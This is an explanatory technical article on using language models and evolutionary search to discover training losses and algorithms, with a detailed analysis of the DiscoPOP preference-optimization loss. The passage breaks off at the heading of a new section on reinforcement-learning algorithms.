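# Language-model search for new learning objectives, training algorithms and ways to decompose neural networks

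## Learning objectives and how programs have searched for them

A learning objective, or loss function, is the formula whose value a computer reduces when it trains a machine-learning model. Researchers have traditionally written these formulas themselves, starting from a mathematical argument and then using trial and error. Since 2024, several groups have used large language models for part of this work. The language model writes a candidate objective, a computer trains a model with it, and the resulting score goes into the prompt for the next candidate. The same procedure can search for whole training algorithms. In principle, it could also search for new ways to decompose a trained neural network into pieces that people can understand, which researchers often do with small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders. It is much less clear whether that search could produce a new method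 or only variations on existing designs.

### What training does

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and repeats one step many times: compute the loss on some data, work out for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly, and shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Those rates of change together form the gradient, hence the name gradient descent. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the size of the step, one update is

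θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

The loss decides what the model ends up learning. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and must answer the data 1, 2 and 9 with one guess:

- Squared error, (θ − 1)² + (θ − 2)² + (θ − 9)², is lowest at θ = 4, the mean.
- Absolute error, |θ − 1| + |θ − 2| + |θ − 9|, is lowest at θ = 2, the median.

Both lines use the same data, model and procedure. The outlying 9 pulls only the first answer upward. Neither answer is wrong, and the losses can't be used to decide which is better, because each answer has the lowest loss under its own formula.

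Comparing two losses requires a measurement that is independent of both. The most trustworthy kind is a held-out evaluation, a test that was not used to train the model or choose the loss. Researchers use it to compare the new loss with a baseline, an established method trained under comparable conditions. They also need to repeat the comparison with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters, and changing it changes the result of the same code, sometimes enormously. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one program with three seeds on a simulated pick-and-place task and got scores of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

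### The search problem

A search for objectives consists of two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training with one fixed objective. The outer loop changes the objective. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, use, the outer loop looks for

f* = argmax over f of E[ η(π_K) | train(f) ]

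Here f is the objective, π_K is the model after K steps of training with f, and η measures how well that model performs. E is the average over the randomness in training. The goal is to find the objective whose trained models score best on η, on average.

The formula has both an f and an η because they must meet different requirements. Gradient descent evaluates f at every step, so f has to be quick to compute and has to supply a gradient. The outer loop evaluates η once per training run, and η only has to return a number, such as a percentage of correct answers or a game score. Ranking candidates by their own loss values instead of by η would put f = 0 at the top, because its loss is perfect from the first step even though the model learns nothing from it. The whole search therefore depends on η, and the outer loop has nothing to improve if researchers cannot write down a measure of success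 that a computer can evaluate.

### Tuned formulas and evolved programs

The most direct way to run the outer loop is to give the objective adjustable parameters and tune them automatically. The objective may itself be a small neural network. Li and colleagues place Evolved Policy Gradients (2018) and MetaGenRL (2020) in this family, and they place systems that learn a neural update rule close to it. DiscoRL (2025) is the best known of those systems. A drawback is that the resulting list of coefficients or network can be hard to interpret even when it works well, a point Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) make about learned optimizers in *AutoML-Zero*.

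Real and colleagues searched over programs. An algorithm in AutoML-Zero consists of three functions: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one uses the right answer to adjust the memory. Each function is a sequence of instructions from a list of 65 mathematical operations, roughly those taught by the end of high school. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and every machine-learning concept. The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, the computer deletes the oldest program, picks a few others at random, copies the best of them and changes the copy at random, for instance by inserting an instruction.

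Good programs are very rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolution did better than random sampling, and its most striking result was the rediscovery of a two-layer neural network with backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in a network. For that experiment, however, Real and colleagues made the search easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the length of each function to match the known solution.

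A second experiment lifted those restrictions and carefully separated search from testing. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which gives 45 tasks of the form "tell class A from class B". Evolution ran on 36 of these tasks. The other nine were used to choose among the evolved programs, and the official test images were held back until the end. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy over five seeds, against 82.22% for a two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. The gain of about two points over the network looks real, because each baseline received as much computing time for tuning as the evolved program had used for discovery and tuning together. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs together, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and accumulated its weights over the course of training.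 Real and colleagues traced each of these techniques to close relatives in the literature, so only the combination was new.

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, aimed the same kind of evolution at the loss alone. In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated cart with a pole to balance, and collects rewards. Their agents hold a network Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. The standard loss for such a network, the temporal-difference loss, is δ², where

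δ = Q(s_t, a_t) − (r_t + γ max_a Q_targ(s_{t+1}, a))

The bracketed term is a second estimate of the same quantity, made one step later, after the agent has received the reward r_t. Q_targ is an older copy of the network, and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. Candidates were graphs of at most 20 operations, and the search scored each one by the sum of an agent's normalized returns over several training environments. One search took about 72 hours on 300 processors and went through about 20,000 programs, roughly 70% of which computed the same function as an earlier program.

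Starting from random programs and scoring on two environments, the search rediscovered the temporal-difference loss exactly. When the population started from that loss instead, it produced two formulas that were new. The simpler one, DQNReg, is

L = δ² + 0.1 · Q(s_t, a_t)

The extra term lowers the network's estimates of future reward. Networks trained on δ² alone tend to overestimate it, but Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates settle well below the true values. Over ten seeds, DQNReg still matched or beat the established algorithms on almost all the environments, including many that the search had never used. The evidence from Atari video games is weaker because it covers only four games and takes its baseline figures from older papers, though some of the margins are large (65,516 points against 39,544 on one game). Co-Reyes and colleagues noted that DQNReg resembles two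 methods that other researchers had published in 2020, which also limit value estimates. The search had found, without being told to look for it, an idea that people in the field were pursuing at about the same time.

### A language model that writes the code

Both of these systems changed programs blindly, and they paid for it in the number of candidates. A language model has read much of the published literature and can propose a change that a knowledgeable programmer might make. It also removes the fixed list of operations, since any code that runs is a legal candidate. The loop that Lu and colleagues used is about the simplest version:

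1. The experimenters write a prompt that contains several established objectives as code, the score each one reached, a description of the problem and the format that an answer must have.
2. The language model writes a new objective as a short function.
3. A program runs unit tests on the function, quick checks such as whether the output has the right shape. If one fails, the error message goes into the prompt and the language model tries again.
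4. The function replaces the old objective in a training script, and the script trains a model.
5. An evaluation gives the trained model a score, the η of the formula above.
6. The score joins the prompt, and the loop returns to step 2 until the scores settle or the experimenters' limit on rounds runs out.

The template is everything that the experimenters hold constant: the rest of the training script, the function's inputs and the kind of output it must return. The language model's parameters also stay fixed within this loop, so the search accumulates information only in the prompt.

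Lu and colleagues first tried the loop on CIFAR-10, with GPT-4 as the language model and training runs of five passes over the data. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. GPT-4 began with a known softened version of cross-entropy and adjusted the amount of softening. It then switched to a squared-error loss, which scored better, and then added the two losses together, which scored better still. The three best losses also did well with other network designs and with runs of 100 passes. These results are more informative than the original scores, because the search had used those scores to guide its proposals. Lu and colleagues stress that the proposals built on one another rather than being drawn at random from the literature. That seems fair, though every ingredient they describe was familiar. The main search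 in the same paper, which produced a loss called DiscoPOP for fitting language models to human preferences, needed only about 100 candidates.

### Populations and selection

If a search uses a single growing prompt and the early candidates lead toward a mediocre idea, later ones tend to be refinements of it. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had already dealt with this by keeping a population of candidates, as the older evolutionary systems did. It was applied to mathematics, and no models were trained. One task was the cap set problem, which is to find as many points as possible in a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, such that no three lie on a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, that adds points one at a time in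 order of priority. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities.

Each FunSearch prompt shows two earlier functions, the weaker one first, labelled as version 0 and version 1, and ends with the header of a version 2 for the language model to complete. A program runs the result, discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise stores it with its score. The stored functions are divided among separate "islands" that evolve independently. Periodically, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good function from a surviving one. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The search used on the order of a million samples from the language model, which was feasible because scoring a candidate took minutes at most. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed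 skeleton may rule out some programs, but they kept it because results were better with it.

Training a neural network to score each candidate makes a million samples unthinkable. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that gets by with thousands and can spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate. The user marks which blocks of a codebase may change and supplies an evaluation function. The system then repeats a short cycle:

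- It draws a parent program and some others, as inspiration, from a database.
- It builds a prompt from them, with their scores.
- The language model returns a set of edits to the parent.
- The evaluator scores the edited program, and the database stores it.

Candidates first go through tests that take little compute, and only those that do well go on to tests that take a lot. The database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each distinct type, not just the best overall.

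One of the AlphaEvolve results is a search over a loss function. Finding a way to multiply two matrices with few scalar multiplications amounts to writing a particular array of numbers as a sum of few simple terms, and gradient descent can look for such sums. The starting loss measured only how far the sum was from reproducing the array. Among other changes, the system added a penalty on entries far from a whole or half number, since an exact answer needs round values. AlphaEvolve scored each program by the smallest number of terms it reached and the share of random seeds that reached it. Gradient descent could not have used the number of terms directly, because it has no gradient. For 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries, the evolved programs found a method that uses 48 multiplications, while the best general method had needed 49 for 56 years. It is debatable how much credit the system deserves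 for the idea of round values, because Novikov and colleagues had asked for near-whole-number solutions in the prompt.

They also switched off parts of the system one at a time. On the matrix problem, results got worse when each prompt showed only the original program and none of its improved descendants, and also when the language model could edit only the loss. The second finding matters for template design because some of the gain came from changes to the optimizer, starting values and loss that worked together, which a template with a single slot for the loss does not allow. Both findings are based on three runs per setting.

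Population-based search may still be inefficient. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common edit by far was a change to numerical constants, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. After 100 rounds of search, the best program was typically only four to six generations removed from the initial one. The tasks did not include finding learning objectives, so the proportions may differ there, but the systems would probably still reintroduce deleted code.

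The newest systems drop the fixed selection rule. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues released *AgentDiscover* in October 2026. It uses a coding agent, which is a language model that can run programs and read the results. The agent queries the record of past attempts and decides what to try next. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, who gave 30 fixed search strategies equal budgets and found that none was reliably better than a simple baseline.

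### General objectives and rewards for one task

In reinforcement learning, a program can write either the loss, which turns rewards into changes to the parameters, or the reward itself. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write reward functions for simulated robots. According to the perspective article *Materials science in the era of large language models*, Eureka puts the best reward functions so far back into the prompt, along with training statistics such as how long the robot stayed upright, and the language model writes a new batch. These rewards outperformed expert-written ones on a large majority of tasks.

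The search loop for reward functions is nearly the same as the one for losses, but its results apply much more narrowly. A reward for staying upright applies to one robot and is irrelevant to a board game, whereas a loss such as DQNReg uses only rewards, situations and value estimates, which every task of this type has. Lu and colleagues likewise distinguish rewards specific to one environment from objectives for general use.

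A search with general inputs can still produce a result that is specific to the tasks used for scoring. When Co-Reyes and colleagues scored candidates on the pole-balancing task alone, the search found the temporal-difference loss without its discount γ, which works well for that task. When Real and colleagues evolved programs on a single task, the resulting program stored the answer as constants, and it took 100 tasks to force the search to produce code that learns.

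## Searching for preference-optimization losses

Lu and colleagues' search, which found DiscoPOP, is worth examining closely because the established losses for training on human preferences share one short formula and differ in only one function. DiscoPOP is also simple enough to work through by hand.

### Preference data and the template

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, an answer y_w that a rater preferred and an answer y_l that the rater rejected. Training usually starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. The aim is to make preferred answers more likely without letting the model drift too far from a frozen copy of that starting model, called the reference model π_ref.

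The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. In the first, a reward model r(x, y) learns to score answers. It relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which a rater prefers y_w with probability

P(y_w ≻ y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the second stage, reinforcement learning looks for the model π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

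The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of π's answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning:

1. The π that maximizes the expression above has a known form, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
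2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels and the difference is βρ, with ρ = log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).
4. Putting the model in training in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

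So ρ measures how much the model has shifted toward the preferred answer since training began. Suppose the reference model gives y_w a log-probability of −40 and y_l one of −38, and the trained model gives them −35 and −43. Then ρ = 5 − (−5) = 10. With β = 0.05, βρ is 0.5 and the DPO loss is 0.47.

Only step 4 depends on the logarithm of σ. Lu and colleagues credit Tang and colleagues (2024) with observing that any function f of a single number can replace this logarithm, which gives the template f(βρ). Two other published methods fit this template. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error, up to a rescaling of β, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge, which falls in a straight line to zero and stays there.

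| Method | f(z), with z = βρ | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three losses train the model to correct a pair it ranks wrongly, but they treat a pair it has already learned differently. DPO keeps widening the margin between the two responses, with a gradient that shrinks as the margin grows. SLiC has no gradient beyond z = 1, and IPO narrows the margin once it exceeds a target value.

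### The search with GPT-4

The pilot on small photographs gave some evidence that the scores in the prompt mattered. When Lu and colleagues withheld them, GPT-4 proposed worse losses and failed to refine its ideas. Changing the sampling temperature, or leaving the weaker candidates out of the prompt, made little difference.

The main search prompted GPT-4 to act as a machine-learning researcher, be creative and draw on the literature on classification losses. GPT-4 had to return its reasoning, a name and a Python function. For each pair of answers, the function took both answers' log-probabilities under the model and under the reference, and returned one loss. The established losses in the prompt were DPO, SLiC, IPO and a pairwise form of KTO, a loss that Ethayarajh and colleagues based on the psychology of gains and losses.

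The search then used each valid candidate loss to train a copy of Gemma, Google's open model with 7 billion parameters, that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Each run made two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs, with β fixed at 0.05 and all other settings unchanged. A run took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors, so the roughly 100 candidates needed some 50 hours of training. The search scored each trained model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4, which had also written the candidate losses, graded the answers on a scale up to 10.

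Lu and colleagues published the log of one run, in which GPT-4 drew on a range of known techniques but reasoned carelessly. It first added a margin to DPO (7.71, against DPO's 7.89), then summed DPO and the hinge (7.74), reweighted the sum (7.86), squared the logistic loss (7.60) and borrowed a weighting scheme from object detection (7.84). It misread its own results twice, once writing that the sum of DPO and the hinge had slightly outperformed plain DPO, when it had scored lower. A later candidate was meant to give "older samples" less weight, but its code weighted pairs by their position in the batch, which is unrelated to age. That candidate scored 7.87, and GPT-4 took the result as encouragement for weighting schemes in general. Its next proposal, PADLL, gave half weight to pairs that the model ranked wrongly relative to the reference. It scored 7.94, the best in the log. Bad reasoning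 can evidently still lead to a useful candidate, because the loop tests only the code.

### The losses it found

Lu and colleagues listed seven high-scoring losses. In the table, L is the DPO loss, H is the hinge loss and E is the exponential loss e^(−z). The last two columns come from a later test, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's own on more than 800 instructions. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

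| Loss | Formula | MT-Bench | Win rate, % | Length-controlled, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | L(z) | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 |
| DPO, public model | L(z) | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 |
| SLiC | H(z) | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 |
| KTO, pairwise | separate terms for the two answers | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 |
| DBAQL | v·L(z/0.9) + (1 − v)·E(0.9z); v rises with the variance of ρ in the batch | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 |
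| AQL | q·L + (1 − q)·H; q falls as z rises | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 |
| PADLL | 0.9·L if ρ ≥ 0, 0.45·L if ρ < 0 | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 |
| AQFL | r·L + (1 − r)·H; r rises with ρ's distance from a batch statistic | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 |
| CELL | ½·L + ½·E | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | (1 − σ(z/τ))·L + σ(z/τ)·E, τ = 0.05 | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
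| PFL | ½·L(ρ) if the model favours y_w, otherwise 2·H(ρ) | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 |

All seven losses reweight or blend three known curves, and some differ from DPO less than their names suggest. DBAQL, which had the best search score, sets its blend by the variance of ρ in the batch, and each processor's batch held two pairs. When the two values of ρ differ by about three, 99% of the weight falls on the DPO term, so for much of training DBAQL is probably close to DPO with β raised from 0.05 to 0.056. Its lead on MT-Bench is 0.09 points, which may be within the noise, and it did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval.

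DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven losses on the search score. After the search, Lu and colleagues singled it out and named it because it did consistently well on later tests and had an unusual shape. The search itself did not use those tests.

### Results on other tasks

On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP won 13.21% of comparisons with GPT-4, and DPO won 11.23%. If the two errors are independent, the gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, which covers only the sampling of test questions and not variation between training runs. PADLL and AQFL scored slightly higher than DiscoPOP, but within the error. With length control, DiscoPOP won 14.78%, almost the same as the public DPO model's 14.73%, although the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained won only 12.81%. DiscoPOP's clearest success was in length-controlled comparisons with the model from before preference training, where it won 65.18% (±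 0.32) and DPO won 63.34% (± 0.30).

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts. Lu and colleagues trained on about 8,000 preference pairs, and GPT-4 compared 694 of the resulting summaries with ones that human raters had preferred. DPO scored slightly higher than DiscoPOP. Its summaries beat the human-preferred ones 88.27% of the time and DiscoPOP's 87.63%, with errors of about one point. With length controlled, the figures were 82.82% and 81.88%. PADLL led slightly before the length correction (88.54%) but fell to 76.13% after it. AQFL, which had the best length-controlled score on AlpacaEval, scored below DPO on both measures.

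In the third task, GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, had to continue the first few words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the test needed no language-model judge. Lu and colleagues varied β and plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. For β from 0.025 to 0.1, DiscoPOP gave a higher reward than DPO at a smaller divergence. At β = 0.5 and 1, the reward fell for both losses, though DiscoPOP generally stayed ahead. DiscoPOP had trouble converging when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher.

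These results support a modest claim: DiscoPOP is about as good as DPO and sometimes better, within a limited range of β.

### The DiscoPOP formula by hand

With z = βρ, the loss is

f(z) = (1 − σ(z/0.05)) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + σ(z/0.05) · e^(−z)

The factor σ(z/0.05) switches between the two losses. It is near 0 for pairs with negative z, where the DPO loss applies, and near 1 for pairs with positive z, where the exponential loss applies.

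| z = βρ | Weight on the exponential | log(1 + e^(−z)) | e^(−z) | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 2.72 | 1.31 |
| −0.1 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The logistic and exponential curves both fall steadily as z rises, but their blend does not. It switches from the logistic curve to the exponential, which is always higher (by about 0.31 at z = 0), and the switch happens over such a narrow interval that the loss rises. The loss falls to a local minimum of 0.786 at z ≈ −0.12, rises to a local maximum of 0.878 at z ≈ 0.07, and then falls toward zero. A convex function cannot rise and then fall, so this loss is non-convex, unlike the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses.

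Training begins on the rising stretch, at ρ = 0 for every pair, because the model starts out identical to the reference model. The DPO loss has a slope of −0.5 there, so lowering it raises ρ. The DiscoPOP loss has a slope of +0.78, so lowering it reduces ρ and makes the rejected answer relatively more likely. If only a pair's own gradient changed its ρ, then ρ would fall into the dip and stay there.

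Most pairs must get over the bump, or the trained models would be poor. They probably can because the obstacle is small. At β = 0.05 the bump lies at ρ ≈ 1.4 and the dip at ρ ≈ −2.4, and an answer's log-probability is a sum over all its words, so updates from other pairs can easily carry a pair across. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reversed gradient might help by acting as a curriculum or by adding randomness, but they did not test either idea by removing the bump.

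The same arithmetic fits the failures at extreme values of β. The bump stays at the same βρ, so its position in ρ depends on β. At β = 0.01, the bump moves out to ρ ≈ 7 and the dip to about −12, which makes escape much harder. Lu and colleagues saw the model get stuck writing mostly negative reviews at this value, and they suspect the dip is the cause. At β = 2.5, the whole rise spans less than 0.1 in ρ, so the gradient with respect to ρ becomes very large. The loss spiked and the model collapsed at this value. Lu and colleagues think limiting the size of the gradient might prevent this.

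The dependence on β comes from the template. GPT-4's code computed the switch as σ(ρ) and left out β. Because the search kept β at 0.05 throughout, the omission could not be detected from the scores. Lu and colleagues found that five of the seven losses mishandled β in a similar way, and they added τ = 0.05 to the published formulas to correct this. They suggest requiring candidate losses to multiply ρ by β before any other operation on it.

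They also asked whether the dip might collect pairs with unreliable labels. In the film-review data, 1.35% of the pairs lay between the dip and the bump. The two reviews in such a pair differed in sentiment score by 0.98 on average, against 3.90 for the other pairs, so the better review was harder to identify. But the published breakdown casts some doubt on the dip's special role. It gives an average gap of 1.14 for the 92% of pairs beyond the bump and 4.09 for the 6% below the dip, which fits the overall average of 3.86 only if the two gaps were swapped. If so, the pairs below the dip were nearly as ambiguous as those inside it. Ambiguous pairs may simply be hard to learn, whether or not they end up in the dip. A comparison with a model trained by DPO would help to settle this.

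PADLL's value also jumps upward at ρ = 0, from 0.31 to 0.62, but the jump comes from a yes-or-no test that has no gradient. The loss's gradient always favours the preferred answer and is half as strong for wrongly ranked pairs. PADLL matched DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval without a trap at the starting point, so the bump is probably not why DiscoPOP worked.

Besides the narrow range of β, Lu and colleagues list two main limitations. They tried only a few ways of prompting for proposals, and they relied on GPT-4, a closed model that makes the search costly and hard to reproduce.

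### What other comparisons show

No independent comparison that includes DiscoPOP seems to have appeared, so the evidence for it rests on its discoverers' experiments. Comparisons of hand-written losses give some reason for caution. *SimPO* (2024) tuned each baseline thoroughly and found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over DPO. In the experiments in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) on four starting models, the best loss differed between benchmarks. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports that several variants brought no consistent gain over the SimPO loss and were often more sensitive to their settings. Lu and colleagues kept every setting as it was for DPO, which is fair to DPO but leaves open how the losses would rank after tuning. The loss is also only one of several choices, and *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025),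 which puts DPO, IPO and SimPO into a single mathematical family, also varies the number of answers per prompt and the quality of the reward model.

The SimPO loss itself shows what the search could not have found:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

SimPO uses no reference model, includes a margin γ and divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, |y|. GPT-4 could have dropped the reference model, and it did try a margin. It could not have divided by length, because its functions received the log-probabilities of whole answers but not the answers' lengths. The template therefore excluded SimPO, which other researchers published at about the same time and which later work treats as one of the strongest losses.

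In all four setups in *SimPO*, DPO and SimPO had the same MT-Bench grade to one decimal place under one of the two judges, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by roughly four to six points. A search guided by MT-Bench could easily have missed such an improvement.

### A search without a language model

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, widened the template and tuned it numerically instead of having a language model write code. DPO takes logarithms of probabilities because the KL divergence contains a logarithm. Alfano and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a broader family of distance measures, the Bregman divergences, each of which comes from a function called a mirror map. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives a quantity to maximize,

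g( β[ h(π(y_w)) − h(π_ref(y_w)) − h(π(y_l)) + h(π_ref(y_l)) ] )

in which both g and h are free, provided that they are increasing. Setting h to the logarithm and g to log σ gives DPO back. A second version drops the reference model and adds a term that rewards imitation of the preferred answer.

The search represented these functions with small neural networks. At each step it made 256 slightly altered copies of the objective, trained an agent with each, and moved the objective's parameters in the direction that had produced better agents. This many training runs would take far too much compute with a language model, so Alfano and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot. It could already walk and had to learn, from 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, to walk without one of its legs. The simulator supplied the true reward. An agent that had mastered the task scored about 3,900, and the original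 walker scored 1,700.

The evolved objectives clearly beat the hand-written ones when the data were poor. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, the best evolved objective scored 3,417 (± 82) and the best hand-written method about 2,050, over 25 agents each. With recordings of mixed quality, the evolved objective scored 3,627 (± 79) and the hand-written method 3,117 (± 185). When Alfano and colleagues fixed g at log σ and searched only over the rest, the search produced known methods. With a reference model it arrived at DPO, and without one it arrived at a form of CPO, an earlier loss with an imitation term.

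The best objectives kept a strong gradient after the preferred walk had become the more likely one, whereas the gradients of most hand-written losses shrink at that point. DiscoPOP and PADLL also put more emphasis than DPO on correctly ranked pairs. At βρ = 0.5, DiscoPOP's slope has a magnitude of 0.61, compared with 0.38 for DPO, and PADLL gives correctly ranked pairs twice the weight of other pairs. Two very different searches therefore produced losses with a similar bias.

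On language models, however, the evolved objectives that had rediscovered CPO performed like CPO, and those with a learned g performed poorly. Alfano and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the robot data covered the possible situations densely enough to make greedy optimization safe, while text data is too sparse for that. The second is that the learned functions had been exposed to only a narrow range of log-probabilities, from about −14 to −8, and behaved irregularly outside it.

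Alfano and colleagues designed the loss that did transfer, TA-MPO, by hand after studying the evolved ones. It starts as plain imitation and gradually switches to the SimPO loss. With Gemma, the best of its three schedules won 35.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while DPO won 30.7%. With Mistral, another open 7B model, the figures were 41.6% and 32.8%. With length controlled, DPO was ahead on Gemma (31.0% to 29.1%) and slightly behind on Mistral. Evidence is also mixed that a loss should keep pushing preferred and rejected responses further apart. Raising SimPO's margin γ from 0 to 10, which makes it do so, improved the win rate from 30.5% to 33.6% on one dataset and changed nothing on another. A Llama model judged these tests, so the percentages are not comparable with those for DiscoPOP.

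### Later searches with language models

Searches over post-training objectives have since moved from preference pairs to problems with checkable answers. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that needs no separate network to estimate rewards. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case. Each answer with reward r_i gets an advantage

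A_i = (r_i − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

POISE uses Gemini 3 Pro to propose changes to the GRPO training algorithm, write the code and comment on the results. It stores every attempt with its ancestry, training curves and a written diagnosis. It evaluated GRPO and 63 variants by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 5,000 problems. The best variant raised the search score, a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks, from 47.8 to 52.5.

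That variant combines two changes. One of them, validity masking, addresses a flaw in GRPO, which can reinforce wrong answers for being well formatted. Suppose a badly formatted answer earns −1, a well-formatted wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1. In a group with four badly formatted answers, three well-formatted wrong ones and one correct one, the mean reward is −0.375, so GRPO reinforces the three wrong answers. If only the well-formatted answers count toward the mean, it rises to 0.25, and the wrong answers get a negative advantage.

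The other change, analytic-variance scaling, is harder to credit with an improvement. It computes s as the square root of the mean squared reward minus the squared mean reward, with a lower limit. Apart from that limit and a small constant, this equals the ordinary standard deviation used in GRPO. The score rose from 47.8 to 50.9 with the variant that introduced this change, but that variant also had a stricter formatting penalty and a lower weight on the term that encourages varied outputs. Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination of changes.

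The total gain also depends heavily on one small benchmark, the 2025 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 13 of the 30 problems at least once (43.3%), up from 8 (26.7%). The five additional problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. Xia and colleagues describe the evaluation as held out, and the problems were absent from training, but the same average guided the search. The result has no separate test comparable to DiscoPOP's evaluation on AlpacaEval.

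The best variant descended from an algorithm that scored 44.2, well below GRPO, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded that algorithm before it led to the best variant. Xia and colleagues could also easily change the search's goal by describing a new one in words. When they asked for shorter answers at equal accuracy, one of ten new variants cut the average length by 29% and still scored 51.7.

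Results are less encouraging on benchmarks with properly hidden tests. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write losses, optimizers and other components using some datasets, then tested them on datasets the agents had never seen. None of the benchmark's 14 fields covers preference optimization; the closest is unlearning, in which a trained model has to forget particular data. The agents used three openly available language models, not the strongest of 2026, and usually began with an empty function. The best model produced a valid solution in 66% of attempts. Its Elo rating, a measure based on pairwise comparisons, was 1,031 on the known datasets and 998 on the hidden ones, compared with 1,129 and 1,144 for the standard algorithms.

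In a smaller experiment on quick tasks, Goldie and colleagues let the best agent start from working code instead. The share of valid solutions rose from 75% to 92%, and the new algorithms were often similar to the starting code. The seven losses GPT-4 found were also similar to the working losses it had started with in its prompt.

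## Searching for reinforcement-learning algorithms

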